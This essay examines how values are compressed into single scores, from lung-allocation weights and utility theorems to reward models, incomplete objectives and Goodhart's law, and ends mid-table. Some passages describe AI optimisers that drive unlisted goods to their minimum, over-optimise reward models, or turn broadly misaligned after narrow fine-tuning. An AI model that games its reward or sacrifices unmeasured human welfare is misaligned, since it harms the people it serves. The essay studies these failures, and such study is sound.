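Bertsimas and his team did not choose λ themselves. According to Wang, they simulated hundreds of policies of seven types and recorded the deaths, the transport distances and the differences in access between regions. They then plotted the outcomes to show which policies were worse than some other policy on every count, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The study thus used both methods, since each policy ranked patients automatically by fixed rules, but people could see how many deaths a more equal system would cause or prevent before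 adopting it. The plots covered only the policies the team had thought to simulate and the outcomes it had thought to measure.

Several of the same researchers later helped to write national policy for allocating lungs. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues' *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a score that is a true weighted sum. A committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, gave 25 per cent of the weight each to how soon a patient is likely to die without a transplant and how long the patient is likely to live with one. The rest is divided among being a child (20 per cent), being hard to match for biological reasons (15 per cent), the ease of getting the organ to the patient (10 per cent) and having once donated an organ (5 per cent).

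To help the committee choose, the researchers drew 10,000 random sets of weights, simulated each one 20 times, and trained statistical models to predict the outcomes from the weights. A committee member could then ask which weights would minimise deaths if the typical lung travelled no more than a certain distance, and get an answer in seconds. Papalexopoulos and colleagues think this is a better way to argue, because people find it hard to judge whether distance should count for 10 or 15 per cent, but they do have views about deaths and unequal access.

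The simulations showed that lowering the weight on distance reduced deaths on the waiting list, with diminishing returns below about 10 per cent. The committee chose 10 per cent, which was partly a value judgement. A lower weight would have saved a few more patients but raised transport costs, and the committee decided that this was not worth it. It had also told the researchers in advance to give equal weight to survival without a transplant and survival with one.

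The policy took effect on 9 March 2023. The researchers' simulations projected 62 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, and an independent simulation projected 87. The independent simulation also projected that children would receive transplants at a higher rate and people aged 65 or over at a lower one. These forecasts don't show whether the older patients would accept that trade-off.

A similar plan for livers has stalled. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* (2023) describes work that began in December 2021 to replace fixed patient categories with one composite score. In July 2025, the government agency that oversees OPTN told it to pause the work, and members of the liver committee worried about losing momentum (OPTN, 2025).

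### Weights that engineers set

Driving software also uses weighted sums. Several times a second, the planning program in a driverless car compares possible paths, scores each by adding weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use, and takes the path with the best score. According to Wang, engineers set the weights by trying them in test scenarios, and much of the research is on finding ranges of weights that keep the car reliable in varied conditions. The weights help to determine how much room the car leaves when it passes a cyclist, and so how much of the risk the cyclist bears, though nobody claims that they express a defensible view of how to share risk between passengers, cyclists and pedestrians.

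People choose the rule before a car overtakes or a hospital receives a donated liver, so the car's need to decide quickly does not explain the difference from the liver study. Car makers could simulate hundreds of weightings over millions of miles, publish the injuries and delays each would cause, and let a regulator or the public choose. This would be harder than the transplant researchers' task, because a simulator must predict how other road users react.

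Engineers can at least check how a weight changes a ranking. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training AI systems to search for information by adding a bonus for finding useful material to the score for the final answer. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the developers gave the bonus a weight of 0.25 so that a perfect answer always beats a worthless one. They first tried several weights on 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often each weight reversed the order of two attempts. Even at 0.25, an answer that scores 0.6 with a full bonus gets 0.85 and beats an answer that scores 0.8 without one. The developers could accept such reversals because they had chosen the bonus to help train a better searcher, but a patient who drops down a waiting list because of a weight would want a better reason.

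### When a person's preferences fit one number

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet four conditions, or axioms, a single score can rank all options, both risky and certain, exactly as that person does. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain some of the axioms in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* using an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

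Completeness requires the person to have a view on every pair of options. They may prefer the apple, prefer the banana, or be equally happy with either. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, so anyone who prefers the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate must prefer the apple to the chocolate. Independence means that someone who prefers the apple to the banana must also prefer a coin toss between the apple and the chocolate to the same toss between the banana and the chocolate. Continuity means that if the banana ranks between the other two, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

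The continuity axiom also lets us assign the numbers. Suppose Carla's best option is skiing, which scores 1, and her worst is staying at home, which scores 0. If she would be equally happy with a guaranteed snorkelling holiday and a gamble that gives her a 60 per cent chance of skiing and a 40 per cent chance of staying at home, then snorkelling has a utility of 0.6. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The other axioms guarantee that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

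If Carla's preferences meet the axioms, writing them as one number doesn't distort them. The number describes what she prefers without showing that she is right to prefer it. It doesn't have to be a weighted sum of separate values. For example, someone who judges each of A, B and C by the lower of its two scores can satisfy all four axioms. She gives C a utility of 4 and the coin toss a utility of 0, because A and B each have a utility of 0 for her.

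### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi extended this result to groups in 1955. His theorem is the best-known mathematical argument for adding up different people's welfare, and its premises are surprisingly mild.

The first premise is that each person's preferences meet the four axioms, so each person has a utility function. The second is that the preferences that guide group decisions meet them too. The third, unanimity, is that the group must be indifferent between two options if everyone is, and must prefer one option if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. Everyone must also use the same probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

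The A-B-C example shows why. Let the two scores now be the utilities of two people, Gina and Hugh, and add an option D that gives each of them 5. A coin toss between A and B also gives each an average of 5, so both are indifferent between D and the toss. The third premise requires the group to be indifferent too, and the second puts the group's utility for the toss halfway between its utilities for A and B. D is therefore worth the average of A and B to the group, with no bonus for treating Gina and Hugh equally. C gives each of them only 4, so both prefer the toss to C, and C must be worth less to the group than that average. At least one of A and B is then worth more than C, so a group that accepts Harsanyi's premises can never choose C, however much it cares about equality.

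The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi wanted them to be equal, which requires also assuming that one can compare Gina's gains with Hugh's and that the group should be impartial between them. Gina's preferences are the same whether her utilities run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, but equal weights would give her a hundred times as much influence on the second scale. The economist Lionel Robbins had argued in the 1930s that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. A critic who agrees can accept that the group's utility is a weighted sum and still deny that "equal weights" means anything. Giving up such comparisons also creates a problem, because a rule that uses only people's rankings is subject to the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

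Other critics reject completeness, the assumption that every pair of options can be compared. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether people can compare virtues such as justice and mercy, and Wang argues that a single score depends on this assumption. Some philosophers go further and say that there are no correct weights for certain choices. Anyone who rejects completeness can still use the Pareto frontier, which leaves many pairs unranked.

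People who give one value absolute priority reject continuity. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: the town saves a pound, nothing changes, or somebody dies. Continuity requires a probability of death small enough that a gamble between the death and the saved pound is just as good as no change. Someone who believes that no amount of money justifies any risk to another person's life will deny that such a probability exists. The usual reply is that people drive across town to save a few pounds and accept a tiny risk of killing someone on the way. Someone who rejects continuity can answer that these drivers may be wrong to take that risk.

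Absolute priority is hard to apply in practice. If safety always comes first and analysts can measure it to ten decimal places, two options will almost never tie on safety, so other values will almost never affect the choice. Most proposals therefore protect a value with a constraint. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes the ethicist Robert Veatch's proposal to rank principles of justice above good consequences, so that justice limits the pursuit of benefit. Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, would give livers to the patients who stand to gain most, but would not pass over someone at high risk of dying soon for a small or uncertain gain. Somebody must still decide what counts as high risk or a small gain. Keeping a constraint can also imply a trade-off, because if relaxing it slightly would save ten lives a year, the people who keep it are choosing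 it over those lives.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying independence to the group. Suppose the group has one kidney to give and is indifferent between giving it to Gina and giving it to Hugh. Independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing it to Gina. Many people think the toss is fairer, because it gives Hugh a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can count "having had a fair chance" as part of the outcome, so that the two cases differ and preferring the toss no longer violates independence. But if defenders may redescribe outcomes whenever independence has an unwelcome implication, the axiom no longer rules out much.

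### Whether one reward can express any goal

AI researchers have had a similar argument about reinforcement learning. In this method, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues argued that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. A squirrel needs perception, memory and movement to gather nuts, and in their view it could develop all three by pursuing one reward. They acknowledged that agents have several objectives, but said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

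Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted combinations miss the options where the frontier curves inward, and that a single number cannot express the absolute priority of one value over another. They would give the program a separate reward for each objective. A program that has learned about safety and speed separately can adjust almost at once if its users decide that safety matters more, while a program trained only on the total may have to start learning again. They also argued from biology that an animal needs to track pain and hunger separately, because it must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours.

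The reply's objection applies to Silver and colleagues, because they had mentioned weighted combinations. But the lower-score rule picks C with a single number, so the dents alone do not rule out every single-number reward. The difficulty is that reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, and a reward based only on the latest step cannot express a goal that depends on the whole record. Suppose a program scores (10, 0) on Monday and (0, 10) on Tuesday. Both of its totals are 10, so its lower total is 10. But if its daily reward is the lower of that day's two scores, it gets nothing on either day.

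In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the program's most recent experience. They also gave efficient algorithms that determine whether such a reward exists for a given task and, if so, construct it.

A case about fairness shows how this can happen. A program handles two identical applications for a grant, and its designers want it to approve both or refuse both. Let the rewards be a for approving the first application and b for refusing it, and c and d for the same decisions on the second. Approving both earns a + c, and refusing both earns b + d. The two unequal treatments earn a + d and b + c. The equal treatments and the unequal ones have the same total, a + b + c + d, so the equal ones can't both earn more than both unequal ones. The designers can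 solve the problem by showing the program its first decision when it makes the second, and rewarding it for a match.

Bowling and colleagues then worked out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including risky ones. If those preferences meet the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a suitable reward always exists. At each step, it equals the change in the utility of the program's history so far. But calculating it may require remembering everything that has happened. For a Markov reward, the preferences must also meet a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same experience to the start of two possible futures may shrink or remove the difference in value between them, but must not reverse it. The grant program without a record of its first decision breaks this axiom, because approving the second application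 is better than refusing it if the first was approved, but worse if the first was refused.

Under their theorem, a single Markov reward, with a suitable rule for discounting the future, can express a goal if and only if the preferences meet all five axioms. This partly supports both sides. Silver and colleagues are right that one number can represent a very wide range of goals, including some trade-offs that no weighted sum can make, but Vamplew and colleagues are right about absolute priority, which violates the continuity axiom. If people have no settled preference between some outcomes, their goals violate completeness, so no single reward can represent those goals faithfully.

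More recent work has not overturned the theorem. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that it settles Sutton's hypothesis as stated, but questions whether evolution pursues the kind of goals the hypothesis was meant to describe. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) sides with Vamplew and colleagues, partly because the human brain uses several chemicals to process reward. That is weak evidence, since preferences shaped by many physical signals can still be described by one number. The paper also concedes that rewards with several parts are complex to design.

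The dispute also extends to chatbot training. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that adding helpfulness and safety scores together can let a very helpful answer make up for a serious safety breach. They want developers to keep the scores separate and treat some safety requirements as constraints. In a pilot test, they gave four current models 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between the people affected or missing information, and judged that only 13.7 per cent of the responses recognised the difficulty and handled it properly. They say the test demonstrates what ordinary evaluations miss. It cannot show that single scores caused the failures, because it did not include a comparable model trained with separate scores.

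## Why values are reduced to a few measures

The score that ranks American patients for donated lungs has six parts. Patients and their families care about more than six things. For example, a man with three young children at home gets no points for them. Value compression means representing many values with fewer measures in this way. The pressure to compress comes partly from the amount of information a full list of values would require, and partly from the offices that have to use the result.

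### Four ways to compress

The simplest way to reduce values to a few measures is to leave some out. The World Values Survey asks people in nearly a hundred countries about religion, politics, work and family. *World Value Survey Data*, a note on choosing survey questions for a computer model, says that almost all of the several hundred variables could be useful, but including them all would make the model too detailed. The modeller therefore concentrated on variables linked to two broad dimensions, but found that there were still too many variables.

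Another way is to merge values that tend to go together. In countries where people value religion more, they also tend to value national pride and respect for authority more, so a researcher can give each country one score for all three.

A designer can also replace a value with a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of proxies on social media. A user wants meaningful connection, but the recommendation software measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue.

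Finally, an analyst can keep two values but fix the exchange rate between them, as the town did when it added £300,000 to the cost of each road plan for every household the plan would displace. With a fixed rate, the town can no longer treat an elderly widow's home differently from a landlord's empty flat.

### Counting the trade-offs

Suppose the town instead lists everything its residents care about, and the list has 60 values. Each value can be paired with 59 others, which makes 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs. If a resident spends five minutes on each pair, deciding how much of one value she would give up for the other, she will need almost four working weeks to finish.

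The task becomes impossible if the importance of a value depends on which others are at stake. Privacy may hardly matter in a decision about street lighting until the police ask for cameras on the lamp posts. Each of the 60 values can be present or absent, so there are 2⁶⁰ combinations (about 1.15 billion billion), and judging one every second would take more than 36 billion years.

Some assumptions make these numbers much smaller. If a resident considers a quiet street worth two trees and a tree worth three benches, then to be consistent they must consider a quiet street worth six benches. The resident then needs only 59 exchange rates, one between a chosen value and each of the others, provided that the rates don't change with the context. If values affect each other's importance only in pairs, 1,830 numbers are enough, one for each value and one for each pair. If the values fall into ten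 groups of six, and only values in the same group affect each other, the resident has 640 combinations to judge.

These are assumptions about what people value, and the residents could reject them. Someone who thinks a home and a sum of money are incommensurable will not accept that every value can be converted to a common measure. The larger count makes it impossible to ask about every combination, but it doesn't rule out learning a rule that covers them all. Good chess players can judge positions they have never seen, even though there are far more positions than anyone could list.

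### Nayebi's theorem about agreement

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi argues in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026, first released in 2025) that agreeing on a long list of values takes a lot of work, however clever the method.

His model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents don't know which state they are in, but each has its own starting probabilities and some private information. They announce their estimates of the expected score and revise them as they hear from the others. They have agreed when, on every objective, any two agents' estimates differ by at most a small amount ε, with a probability above 1 − δ.

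Nayebi assumes that his agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and communicate honestly, so real people should need at least as much communication to agree. He proves that in some cases, for N agents to agree on M objectives to within ε, any method needs at least about M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, up to a constant factor. Ten times as many objectives raise this minimum tenfold, and twice as many agents raise it fourfold.

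He concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and that people will have to agree on a shorter list or on priorities. In related work he proposes a small set of values for corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off.

The formula alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. With 60 objectives, 1,000 agents and a tolerance of one part in a thousand, it gives about 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes, ignoring the constant factor. The number of bits grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, for example because every state of the world needs its own objective. This is the earlier case of the 2⁶⁰ combinations, which arises only if values follow no simpler pattern.

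The formula gives only a minimum, and the true figure may be far higher. Nayebi shows that agreement is always possible in his model, but the number of messages his procedure might need grows with the seventh power of the number of agents. In his example for agents with limited computing power, the estimated number of steps exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. The estimate is for one procedure, and a faster one may exist. The example has only two agents and one objective, so a shorter list of values wouldn't help.

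A more basic limitation is that the agents disagree only about facts, by the definition used earlier. They share a scoring function for each objective but differ about which state of the world they are in. The model therefore leaves out disputes between residents who expect the same traffic and demolitions but weigh homes differently against money. A defender could treat the correct exchange rate between homes and money as another unknown fact, and the residents' opinions as evidence about it. But that would assume a correct rate exists, which people also dispute.

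### Whether values must be simple to be learnable

A machine might also learn values by watching what people do. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this can work only if human values have few dimensions. According to the post, they do, because evolution had to steer behaviour through a small number of channels in the brain. People's inconsistency would then be a side effect of this compression, and an encouraging sign for anyone trying to teach a machine human values.

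The post relies on a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an expert act and works out what the expert is trying to achieve. If the expert's goal is a weighted sum of k features, the program can do nearly as well as the expert after m demonstrations, where

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is the permitted error, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and γ is closer to 1 the further ahead the expert plans. With the post's values of 0.1 for ε and 0.05 for δ, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

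| Planning horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post treats 20 billion demonstrations as hopeless and a reduction by a factor of about 200 as a possible way out. But Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, and doesn't show that a program would fail with fewer. The horizon, or number of steps, also matters about as much as the number of values. A program that learns 1,000 features over ten steps needs less than twice as many demonstrations as one that learns ten features over a hundred steps. The post's author claims confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

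The post also cites research on language models in which four components, accounting for about 15 per cent of the total variance, reproduced nearly all the effect of training on human preferences. A commenter adds that training a model to write bad code can also lead it to give false medical advice and support Hitler, and that one or a few directions in the model's internal activity often control this change.

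Another commenter replies that a concept can have a single direction in a model and still take a lot of information to describe. A model may also have one direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already contains the knowledge about elephants, or about goodness. The defender of the idea then estimates that a decent approximation of goodness fits in eight gigabytes, because models of that size have one. Eight gigabytes is still much more than a short list of values would need.

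The commenters also question the argument from evolution, because even if the brain's built-in rewards are simple, a person's values also depend on a lifetime of complex experience. And a preference for simple explanations would not be enough to identify the right values. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* points out that two of the simplest accounts of human behaviour are that people are always perfectly rational and that they are always perfectly anti-rational. These accounts fit the same behaviour but imply opposite preferences, so the observer has to assume something about how rational people are.

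To test the claim that values are low-dimensional, the post suggests asking people to choose between many pairs of options. If their values have about ten dimensions, predictions of their choices should improve quickly at first and then level off after roughly 150 comparisons.

### Two axes for the world's values

Survey researchers have tried to find out how few dimensions are enough to compare countries' values. Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, place about 50 societies on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, such as economic security and conformity, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation.

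Researchers derived the axes using factor analysis, which reduces many correlated answers to a few underlying scales. In data from 43 societies in 1990, the two axes accounted for over half of the variance between countries. They appeared again when researchers repeated the analysis later in the decade with 23 more countries. Countries kept almost the same relative positions between survey rounds, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.95.

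The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) says that, despite many nuanced differences, human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions. That is too strong, because almost half of the variance between countries may lie outside them. The share they capture also depends on the questions used, and it rises above 70 per cent with ten indicators closely tied to the two dimensions.

These percentages describe differences between national averages, not between people. Inglehart and Welzel report that countries differ on the map much more than groups within a country do, but that an individual Italian can fall anywhere on it. They also warn that two variables related across countries need not be related across individuals. For example, religion and national pride may rise together from country to country, while a devout pacifist in one of those countries feels no national pride.

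Inglehart and Welzel made the map to compare societies, and it works well for that. Using it to settle a dispute within one town would be a mistake. The method selected axes on which countries differ, and neighbours arguing about school start times may have the same position on both axes but disagree about something the map leaves out.

### Numbers that travel between offices

Institutions might prefer short lists even if machines could handle long ones. Suppose officials visit all 60 households in the path of the town's new road and write three pages about each. The reports may describe a workshop in a garage, or a grandmother who can walk to her daughter's house. The council can't add up 180 pages, and the ministry that pays for roads can't compare them with the reports from 40 other towns. But the ministry can compare a count of 60 households with a count of 85 in a few seconds, without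 knowing anything about either place.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use the term "commensuration" for comparing different things on a common metric. They treat it as a form of power as well as a technique. Whoever sets the metric decides which differences the ministry will see.

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict rules of calculation largely because outsiders distrust their judgement. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, developed more uniform methods of weighing costs against benefits as railways, power companies and rival agencies challenged its projects. An engineer who says a dam is worthwhile may be suspected of doing someone a favour, but he can defend a figure by showing that he followed the rules.

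Institutions can resist the pressure to reduce values to a few measures. Courts, for example, write out their reasons when they decide disputes, and a judgment from one town can guide a judge in another. Edelman and colleagues note that law has precedents, procedures for interpretation, and duties attached to particular roles, which all help later readers apply a text. Applying texts this way is slow and requires trained readers.

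A language model could read all the household reports from 40 towns in minutes and answer the ministry's questions about them. That removes one reason for turning the reports into a count. It does less to reduce distrust, because a resident who loses her home can check a sum more easily than she can check a model's reading of 7,000 pages.

### Written principles and large reward models

Language models are also the strongest argument against the claim that compression is unavoidable. Their developers guide them without specifying 60 values and 1,770 exchange rates. Some write principles in ordinary language and rely on the model to interpret them. Many also use a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. A reward model can have billions of internal settings, so in principle it can treat privacy differently in every context without anyone listing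 the contexts.

Written principles can include many values, but they don't determine what to do when those values conflict. Spizzirri points out that an instruction to be helpful and harmless states the conflict between the two without resolving it. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, and explaining the ideas without the answers could all count as helpful. An optimist can reply that people also apply vague principles sensibly, and that good models often do too. Edelman and colleagues accept that the models are remarkably able interpreters, but object that nobody can verify in advance that a model will interpret a principle the same way in the next case.

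To train a reward model, developers typically show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. They then adjust the model so that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores of the two answers. If 70 per cent of people prefer A, its score should be about 0.85 higher than B's. The gap is the same whether they chose A because it was honest, kind or flattering. Methods based on written principles often also produce a score, which is derived from a model's comparisons of answers against those principles.

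A single final score can reflect many values. Bowling and colleagues showed that one number can represent very complex preferences if those preferences meet certain axioms. A large reward model can therefore avoid dropping or merging values, at least if the people who compared the answers cared about them. It still uses a proxy, because a quick choice between two answers stands in for a judgement about which is better. It also fixes exchange rates between values, though nobody writes them down. Residents could challenge the town's £300,000 at a public meeting, but they would have trouble finding the equivalent figure inside a reward model.

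Somebody also has to choose the comparisons, because there are infinitely many and people can answer only a tiny fraction. Edelman and colleagues argue that this choice depends on a view of what people value. To learn whether someone values integrity, for instance, a researcher has to ask about keeping promises under pressure or telling an unkind truth, and she will think of those questions only if she already knows what integrity is.

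### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose a "thick model of value", which would go beyond choices and slogans to record why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values and to their community's practices. Philosophers similarly call a concept like "cruel" thick because it describes an act as well as condemning it, while "bad" is thin. The model would also set rules for what counts as a value, to keep out passing fads and addictions. Edelman and colleagues compare these rules to a grammar, which limits the form of sentences but not what people say with them.

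Their main example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, who asked people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to in choosing what to say, such as whether the words were kind, supportive or compassionate. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in choosing, and not merely as a means to something else. A survey of preferences would probably have divided the participants into two camps, and asking for principles might have produced "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

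Opponents may discover this way that they share more than their slogans suggest. But two people can both want the chatbot to be compassionate and still disagree about what it should say, because one believes abortion is killing and the other doesn't. Recording "compassion" for both would merge two different views. The rules about form can also exclude a value. Edelman and colleagues give "follow Biblical teachings" as an example of the blanket statements that a text-based approach risks collecting, but a participant who says it may hold exactly that value.

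Thick models could reduce the need for fixed exchange rates. When honesty conflicts with tact, people may find a broader value, such as respect for the listener, that explains when each should come first. That explanation can then guide decisions in cases nobody foresaw, which fixed rates handle badly. The proposal is hard to assess because, according to its proponents, it is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples. If people can't find a broader value they all accept, the system will still have to put one value ahead of the other.

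## What is lost when values are simplified

The harm from using a short list of values depends partly on how hard someone optimises for it. A clerk who ranks two road plans by a few measures may pick a slightly worse road. A program that can move money between all of a town's services may severely underfund the ones missing from its list, because its score doesn't fall when they get worse.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

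*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) begins with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food turned to gold too. He had wished for one thing he wanted and left out the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask when an omission like this is harmful.

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but can change the world only through a robot. The robot's objective function includes only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L, and gives a higher score for more of any attribute it includes. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually cannot raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world until its score is as high as these limits allow.

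If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

The main theorem assumes that no given level of the person's welfare is achievable when some attribute is extremely high or extremely low. The usual reason is diminishing returns, since each extra unit of a good adds less to welfare while using at least as many resources. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete score eventually pushes welfare below any given level, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the person mentioned and however the robot searches. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without the condition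 at least one incomplete score can avoid the fall.

### Four goods and a budget

Suppose a town has a budget of 100 to spend on schools, clinics, parks and libraries, and its welfare is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. The square root gives diminishing returns, since the first 25 spent on a service adds 5 to welfare and the next 25 adds only about 2.1. The town starts by spending 10 each on schools and clinics and 40 each on parks and libraries. It then gives the budget to an optimiser whose objective includes only schools and clinics.

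| Schools and clinics | Parks and libraries | Optimiser's score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 each | 40 each | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| 25 each | 25 each | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 40 each | 10 each | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 45 each | 5 each | 13.4 | 17.9 |
| 50 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimiser helps, because schools and clinics are short of money. A trial that ended at 25 each would have been a complete success. After that, every transfer does harm, although the score keeps rising.

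Welfare falls no lower than 14.1 here because spending cannot go below zero. If welfare were the sum of the logarithms instead, it would fall without limit as spending on parks and libraries approached zero. That would suit goods people can't live without, such as food and water. The severity of the outcome therefore depends on which goods the list omits.

Designers often omit the values that are hardest to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put revenue and engagement quality in the score. When this score is optimised in the simulation, overall utility rises briefly and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with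 every other pair of attributes.

Wang and Huang more recently reached a similar conclusion. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), they proved that an agent optimising a limited set of measures must under-invest in the qualities those measures leave out.

The published NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the paper containing the theorem, was favourable but recorded a concern about how far the result applies to current real-world settings. This concern has some merit because the model's attributes only compete for resources, whereas a town's services may also support one another. If closing the libraries damaged the schools, an optimiser that counted schools would have a reason to keep some libraries open. Real councils also face elections long before they have moved all the money from uncounted services to counted ones.

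### Ways out of the theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest forbidding the robot to change anything its objective doesn't mention. Every gain in the score is then a real gain in welfare. In the town, however, parks and libraries would keep their 80, leaving only 20 for schools and clinics. Those already have equal shares, so the robot can't improve anything. Outside the model, it is also hard to build a machine that leaves alone the many things nobody has listed.

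Another solution is for the person to keep revising the objective. At each stage, the objective should include the attributes where a small increase would do the most good. At the start, an extra pound for schools adds twice as much welfare as an extra pound for parks, so the objective should include schools and clinics. When all four services have 25, the person switches the optimiser off. This works only if the optimiser doesn't waste what it takes from parks and libraries and changes things slowly enough for the person to react.

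The two methods can also be combined. The person names only two attributes, the one where an increase would help most and the one where it would help least, and the robot holds everything else constant. In the town, the optimiser could first even out schools and parks at 25 each, then do the same for clinics and libraries. Welfare rises from 19.0 to 19.5 and then to 20, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under somewhat stronger assumptions, this procedure always converges on the optimum.

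The theorem covers only scores that always reward more, so it also doesn't apply to a satisficing score, which stops rewarding more once there is enough. The engineers of NASA's evolved antenna, for example, stopped rewarding lower reflected power once it was low enough. The town could likewise stop rewarding the optimiser for further increases once schools and clinics reach 25, but someone would have to know that 25 is enough.

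The person in the model can see the state of all four services and knows exactly how much each one matters. But residents who disagree about the value of a library will also disagree about when to switch the machine off.

### Goodhart's law

The town's optimiser did harm even though it measured schools and clinics perfectly. Most proxies are also inaccurate. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody tries to use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. People now usually quote it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

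Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The mildest, called regressional, comes from random error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best. In general, the top scorer on a measure probably has both real merit and a lucky error. If merit and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, candidates who score 10 points above the mean are on average only 5 points better than the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. But a higher score still means more merit on average, and anyone who knows the size of the errors can allow for them.

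In the extremal variant, optimisation moves into a range where the earlier relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, an instrument may measure ordinary winds accurately but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The budget example is similar, because more spending on schools and clinics went with higher welfare up to 25 each and with lower welfare beyond that.

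The causal variant of Goodhart's law occurs when someone changes a measure without producing a matching change in what it is meant to track. For example, a teacher who drills pupils in exam technique raises their marks more than their knowledge, and altering the marks does not improve their knowledge at all.

The adversarial variant involves other people with aims of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred them to collect it. People could exploit the town's charge of £300,000 for each displaced household in a similar way. The two road plans tie at 60 households, so an owner who opposed the road through the neighbourhood could stop it by splitting one house into two flats.

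The damage also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, the effect is weak. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, and among the highest-scoring options a higher score tends to mean a worse result.

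### Over-optimising a reward model

Chatbot developers encounter Goodhart's law when they train a system to score highly on a reward model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a system has three possible answers to a question.

| Answer | How often the system gives it | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
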